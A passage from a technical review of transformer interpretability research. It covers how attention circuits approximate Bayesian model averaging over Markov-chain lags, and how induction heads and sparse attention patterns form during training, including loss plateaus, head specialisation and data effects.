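The two agree exactly when $\eta=1/(m+1)$ (the paper's Theorem 1). The Bayesian expression uses a linear approximation to the log-likelihood, whose slope depends on how much the weights vary under the prior.

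The running example gives a feel for the approximation. With two lags the matching step size is 1/3, and the weights of lag 2 are:

| Sequence | Informative tokens | One step | Bayesian | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 1 | 0.604 | 0.606 | 1 |
| ABABAB | 4 | 0.868 | 0.799 | 1 |

After one informative token, the step is almost exactly right. After four it overshoots. (In the 2025 task the Bayesian weight after ABA was 0.82, because there a single lag produced the whole sequence. One token says less about proportions.)

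The gradient is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the sequence, and a fixed step size would eventually push nearly all the weight onto one lag. D'Angelo and Flammarion address this in Theorem 2, which shows that at equal weights the curvature of the log-likelihood, measured relative to the KL divergence, is at most $(T-m)m^2$. A standard rule in optimisation is to use a step size no larger than one over that bound, so $\eta$ should shrink like $1/T$. Then $\beta = \eta m(T-m)$ stays constant as $T$ grows, as it does in a transformer that averages its scores. The theorem is more useful for this scaling than for the step size itself, because the bound, taken literally, would limit $\beta$ to $1/m$, which barely moves the weights from equality.

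As the sequence grows, the average scores settle at fixed values, so with a constant $\beta$ the estimated weights do too, but generally not at the true weights. In the running example with $\beta=20$, if the true weights are 0.25 for lag 1 and 0.75 for lag 2, the estimate for lag 2 tends to 0.80. If the true weights are swapped, the estimate for lag 1 tends to 0.69. Raising $\beta$ improves the second estimate and worsens the first. The Bayesian answer approaches 0.75 in both cases.

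More steps of mirror descent correct this, because each step recomputes the scores with the current weights. Running to convergence isn't ideal either, since it gives the maximum likelihood solution, which for ABABAB puts a weight of 1 on lag 2 after only four informative tokens. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of lag 2 after each of the first four steps is 0.64, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.86, so stopping after three steps gives a weight close to the Bayesian 0.80.

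D'Angelo and Flammarion also found in their experiments that a few steps came much closer to the Bayesian answer than full convergence did. They propose that stopping early acts like a penalty that keeps the weights spread out. An estimator with such a penalty, set to a suitable strength, performed about as well as the Bayesian one. They base this explanation on known links between early stopping and penalties, but don't prove it for this model.

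### What the trained models do

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained disentangled and standard transformers with three layers and one head per layer, using a vocabulary of five tokens, three to five lags and sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. Both matched the handwritten network and the one-step formula. All of them came close to the Bayesian answer on short sequences but fell behind it on long ones. The trained models' attention patterns agreed with those of the handwritten network, and the disentangled models' first-layer matrix, after a softmax, closely resembled P.

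The training favoured this outcome in two ways. The models learned only from the last position in each sequence, while language models learn from every position. This choice was made because the construction has a single $\beta$, whose best value depends on how many tokens came before. The models also minimised squared error and had no softmax at the output, since a final softmax would distort a weighted average of probabilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion separately tuned the step size of the one-step formula and the handwritten network for each sequence length. The match shows that training can find this solution when the set-up suits it.

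Disentangled transformers with five layers did better, performing about as well as two steps of mirror descent. D'Angelo and Flammarion stress that this similar performance doesn't show that the models run that algorithm. On longer sequences the three training runs differed somewhat, and some beat the two-step formula, so the models may be doing something else. There is also no handwritten five-layer network to compare them with. One step takes three layers in the construction, so if five layers do carry out two steps, the second step would have to reuse some of the work of the first.

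### Two layers when the prompt repeats the structure

Wei and colleagues achieve exact Bayesian model averaging with two layers, whereas the two-layer models of D'Angelo and colleagues failed on the lag task. The results differ because the two studies use different prompts and numbers of heads.

In their task every position has its own source, picked at random from the earlier positions. The prompt contains $L$ complete sequences with the same hidden sources, followed by a new sequence to predict. Layer 1 has one head per example. For the fifth token of the new sequence, say, these heads copy the fifth token of every example, so one vector holds all of them side by side. Layer 2 compares this vector with the one for each earlier position $h'$ and gives that position the score

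$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P\big(x^{(l)}_{h'},\,x^{(l)}_{h}\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}_h$ is token $h$ of example $l$. The softmax turns this sum of logarithms into a product of probabilities, which is exactly the Bayesian weight for $h'$. The lab's circuit applies a softmax to each token's scores before adding them up, and so loses the product.

Trained models came close to this. With ten examples of ten tokens each, seven of the ten first-layer heads learned to copy from matching positions, and second-layer attention picked out the true sources. In a separate run with the first layer's role fixed, the trained comparison matrix was close to $\log P$, apart from shifts that cancel in the softmax.

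The lag task has only one sequence, and the evidence lies along its whole length. Wei and colleagues say a minor modification of their construction would handle what they call "that easier task". One way is for layer 1 to copy the entire past into each position, with a separate head for each distance. Layer 2 can then compare the sequence with a shifted copy of itself for each lag. For 128 tokens and lags 1 to 3, this takes 125 heads in layer 1. The two-layer models that failed had one or three heads per layer, so their failure is compatible with Wei and colleagues' claim. The lab's third layer makes it possible to add up the evidence with far fewer heads.

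## How the circuits form during training

The theory of selective induction heads starts from weights set by hand. Neither D'Angelo and colleagues nor D'Angelo and Flammarion derived how gradient descent reaches such a circuit from random weights, and no later work seems to have done so. The lab and other groups have analysed how simpler parts form, such as ordinary induction heads and heads that attend to fixed positions.

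### Pauses at simpler predictors

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains with two or three possible tokens, drawing a new transition matrix P for every sequence. The models eventually formed induction heads. During training, the loss fell quickly, barely moved for a long time, and then fell quickly again to near the best possible value.

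During the pause, the models' predictions were close to those of a unigram predictor, which uses only how often each token has occurred in the prompt. After the second drop, they were close to those of a bigram predictor, which uses which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token. When each token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guesses, then unigram, bigram and trigram predictions.

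The unigram stage may delay learning. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which token frequencies carry no information, and these models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A simplified model with two trainable parts suggests why. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards the right solution but gives the first layer almost no useful signal, because that signal depends on how far the second layer has already formed. The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour looking back an odd number of steps, although only one step back is useful. The same pattern appeared in the full transformers.

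### Why the loss stops falling

Varre and colleagues saw the same pauses in a 4-gram task, in which each token depends on the previous three. The test loss levelled off first at the loss of the unigram estimator, then at those of the bigram, trigram and 4-gram estimators. They attribute the pauses to stationary points, settings of the weights where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent stops at such a point and moves very slowly near it. A stationary point need not be a minimum, since the loss may still fall if several weights change together.

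The training loss here is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives the next token. Let $p_\theta(s\mid x)$ be the model's probability of token $s$ after the sequence $x$, and $p_\tau(s\mid x)$ the true probability under the rule $\tau$ that generated the sequence. The gradient for a single weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_s\big(p_\theta(s\mid x)-p_\tau(s\mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right]$$

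The first factor in the gradient is the prediction error. The second is the score function, which measures how much a small change in the weight would raise the log-probability of each token. The gradient is zero if the model makes no errors or if the errors cancel.

The running example shows how they can cancel. Two thirds of all tokens are A in the long run, so a unigram predictor always gives A a probability of 0.667. After an A, its error in the probability of A is 0.667 − 0.9 = −0.233, and after a B it is 0.667 − 0.2 = 0.467. Since A's are twice as common as B's, the average error is zero. If the score function is the same after an A as after a B, the gradient is a constant times this average, so it is zero too. The model could improve by treating the two cases differently, but no small change to a single weight would make it do so.

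The general condition works the same way. Suppose the score function depends only on $\tau$ and the last $k-1$ tokens. Averaging the true probabilities over all earlier tokens then gives the probability of the next token given those $k-1$ tokens alone. If the model predicts exactly that probability, the gradient is zero, however much the next token depends on the earlier ones.

To show that transformers have such points, Varre and colleagues built k-gram estimators by hand in a simplified two-layer disentangled transformer. Each head in the first layer copies the token a fixed number of steps back. The second layer compares these copies across positions and averages the tokens at the matching places. For the 4-gram task, three heads copy the last three tokens. A bigram estimator uses only the head that copies the token one step back. The other two heads output zeros, and the second layer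 has zero weights for reading them. Switching on one of these heads has no effect while those weights are zero, and changing the weights has no effect while the head outputs zeros. Both changes have to happen together, but the gradient measures the effect of each separately.

The theorem bounds the size of the gradient at these points:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L\|=\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\,O\big(\|p_\tau(\cdot\mid\text{last }k-1\text{ tokens})-\hat p_k\|^2\big)+O\big(T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}\big)$$

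Here $\hat p_k$ is the k-gram estimate, $T$ is the sequence length and $c$ is the scale of the attention parameters. The first term comes from counting on a finite sequence, and the second comes from attention that isn't perfectly sharp. Both terms vanish as $T$ and $c$ go to infinity together, so the points are only "near-stationary" when $T$ and $c$ are finite. The paper gives an exponential rate for the counting error, although squared errors of estimated frequencies usually fall only like $1/T$. Even at that slower rate, the bound goes to zero if $c$ grows in proportion to $T$.

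The theorem describes the loss at certain points, but it doesn't show that training reaches these points or how it leaves them. Varre and colleagues attribute the escape to the curvature of the loss or to random noise, but don't prove this. Under further assumptions, similar results hold for estimators that match other sets of past tokens, such as only the token two steps back. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which pauses will occur or in what order.

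In a separate trigram experiment with 32-token sequences, two first-layer heads changed their attention patterns over successive plateaus. Both first spread their attention evenly over past tokens, then both attended to the previous token. One of them shifted to the token two steps back only after leaving that plateau.

### How heads come to attend to different positions

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied this separation in a task where some past positions matter more than others. They divided the positions into groups $I(1),\dots,I(h)$ and drew each token from

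$$x_t\sim\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{h}A_k\sum_{i\in I(k)}\alpha_i\,x_{t-i}\Big)$$

where each token is a vector with a single 1, and the weights $\alpha_i$ average the tokens in a group. The matrix $A_k$ turns that average into scores for the next token, and a larger matrix makes its group more important. The groups and matrices are the same in every sequence. The model has nothing to infer from the prompt, so this is not in-context learning, and a single attention layer is enough.

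In the main run, the model had three heads, and the next token depended on the previous 12 positions, divided into three groups of four. Nearer groups mattered more.

| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all positions |
| 60 | All three mainly to the nearest group |
| 300 | Two to the nearest group, one to the middle group |
| 1000 | One head to each group |

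Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive, because all heads learn the same pattern, and the second cooperative. They also trained models with access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 positions. The full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-position model first, then the 8-position model and finally the 12-position model. So at each stage, the full model learns where to attend at the same time as it learns how to use the tokens there.

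Training ended with one group per head, although other solutions were possible. Two heads that each attend to both of two positions, in different proportions, can produce the same predictions if their value matrices compensate. The order of the stages came from the differences in importance. When all three groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together.

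The heads can separate only if they start out slightly different, because identical heads receive identical gradients and so stay identical. When a minimal version of the model was trained with identical heads, it learned the first pattern and never got past it.

On smaller datasets the models went through fewer stages. With 600 training samples, the model gave the third group very little attention, even after it had begun to fit noise in the data. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that when data are scarce, stopping training early in effect chooses a shorter context. This could be an advantage, because the lab had already shown that for linear models of sequences, a context shorter than the true one can reduce the amount of data needed.

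### The regression model behind the proof

To analyse the two phases mathematically, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the task with a regression problem. Each group is now a single position, and the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are uncorrelated vectors. With the positions numbered by importance, the target and the model's output are

$$y^*=\sum_{k=1}^{h}m_k V_k^*x_k+\text{noise},\qquad y=\sum_{r=1}^{h}V_r\sum_{j=1}^{T}s_{r,j}\,x_j$$

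The target matrices $V_k^*$ are orthogonal and have norm one, and the importances satisfy $m_1>m_2>\dots>m_h>0$. Head $r$ learns a value matrix $V_r$ and attention weights $s_{r,j}$, which depend only on position. Under these assumptions, minimising the squared error is a tensor factorisation problem in which the model has to reproduce a table of matrices, one for each position, as a sum of $h$ simple terms.

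The analysis uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When the value matrices start at zero and attention starts even, each value matrix first grows into a mixture of all the target matrices, weighted by importance. This creates a push on the attention to position $k$ proportional to $m_k^2$, where $m_k$ is the position's importance, minus the average over positions. If the first position is twice as important as the second, its push is four times as strong before the average is subtracted. All heads receive nearly the same push, so they all shift their attention towards position 1.

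The first theorem proves that identical heads all end up there, each supplying $1/h$ of that position's contribution. If the heads initially differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, they stay close to this shared path for a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

A second analysis starts near the end of that path, with one head slightly different from the rest. This head's value matrix begins to learn the contribution of position 2 while the head still attends mostly to position 1. That would add an error to the prediction, but the other heads learn the opposite contribution and cancel it. The cancellation fades as that head's attention moves to position 2. Yüksel and colleagues found the same opposing value matrices in the minimal transformer trained on the original task, so the regression model captures this behavior as well as the existence of stages.

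They prove that the free head ends up entirely on position 2, under an approximation in which the other heads adjust much faster. The proof assumes that the head starts with a slight lean towards position 2 and never returns to position 1. It therefore covers separate stretches of training, not a whole run from random weights to the final solution.

### Why attention concentrates on few positions

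Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, asked whether heads concentrate their attention because the task requires it or because of how softmax attention trains. Low entropy here means that most of the weight is on a few positions. They studied a single head whose output is a matrix of value vectors times the softmax of a list of scores $a$, with both trainable. Let $s_i$ be the attention on position $i$ and $u_i$ the extent to which its value vector points in the desired direction. Under gradient flow,

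$$\dot u_i\propto s_i,\qquad \dot a_i\propto s_i\Big(u_i-\sum_j s_j u_j\Big)$$

where the dots denote rates of change. A position with an above-average $u_i$ gains score and hence attention, and more attention makes its $u_i$ grow faster.

For logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, they proved that attention that starts evenly spread converges to a single position. The task doesn't require this, since evenly spread attention could produce the same output. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training keeps pushing attention towards one position, and the total push grows without limit, logarithmically with training time. With squared error, the total push is finite, and attention concentrates only partly.

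Because the scores in this model are the same for every input, the result applies more directly to heads that always attend to the same place than to layer 3 of the selective circuit, whose attention depends on the prompt. The result may help explain attention sinks, where heads put most of their weight on one token, often the first, whatever the text. In a comparison of two language models with 7 billion parameters, attention was much more concentrated in the softmax model than in the one whose attention weights don't have to sum to one.

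### How the training data affect timing and outcome

Concentrated attention also takes time to form. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues analysed a task in which the answer is a fixed linear function of one vector in a sequence of $T$ vectors with $d$ entries each. Attention starts out even, so the relevant vector gets only $1/T$ of the weight and the model learns the linear function slowly. Until the model has learned some of that function, it gets no training signal about where to attend. Once the function and the attention have both started to improve, they reinforce each other and the loss drops suddenly. The plateau before this drop lasts for a time proportional to $T\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

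Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in each sequence, $T$ in the formula becomes $T/B$. Using one particular vector in a fraction $p$ of all training sequences also helps, because the model learns to handle that vector early, which draws attention to the right position. By the lab's formula, the plateau is about a quarter as long with $d=64$ and $p=0.5$.

They then tested transformers on associative recall, where the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys, whose value the model must predict. An induction head solves this task. Repetition within the prompt made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across prompts up to twice as soon, even on test data without repetition. With too much repetition, the models learned strategies that did not generalise, such as choosing the most frequent value in the prompt,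 which often works when the queried key appears several times.

The time to learn the task grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made training take almost five times as long. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a similar exponent, 2, for the time an ordinary induction head takes to form in a model whose training involves only three parameters. The tasks and training methods differ, so the two exponents need not agree exactly.

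The data can also determine which solution a model learns. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) used sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, an output token, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again. The model then has to predict the output token. An induction head can do this, but so can a head that always copies from the middle of the sequence, regardless of what the tokens are, because the two runs of irrelevant tokens are equally long. This positional shortcut fails when their lengths differ.

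Each gap length strengthens its own positional link, between one final position and one halfway point, while all lengths strengthen the same induction mechanism. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, the relative strength of the strongest positional link is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

When every sequence has a gap of 3, $R=1$. When gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common, $R=0.27$. In experiments with two possible triggers, the positional link dominated with the fixed gap, and the induction mechanism dominated with the varied gaps.

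Kawata and colleagues proved that the model generalises to unequal gaps if $R$ is below a threshold and fails on some unequal gaps if $R$ is above a second threshold of the same order. Both thresholds shrink in inverse proportion to the number of possible triggers, because the induction signal is divided among them. The proof covers only a single attention layer that is given the identity of the previous token and doesn't have to learn to find it, with one large gradient step for each weight matrix. Three-layer transformers trained in the ordinary way showed the same trend, but the change from shortcut to induction head was more gradual.

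A dataset could provide this variety and still benefit from repetition, for example by repeating a few triggers at many different distances. Repeating tokens makes attention form sooner, and varying the distances between them makes attention more likely to follow the content of the sequence.
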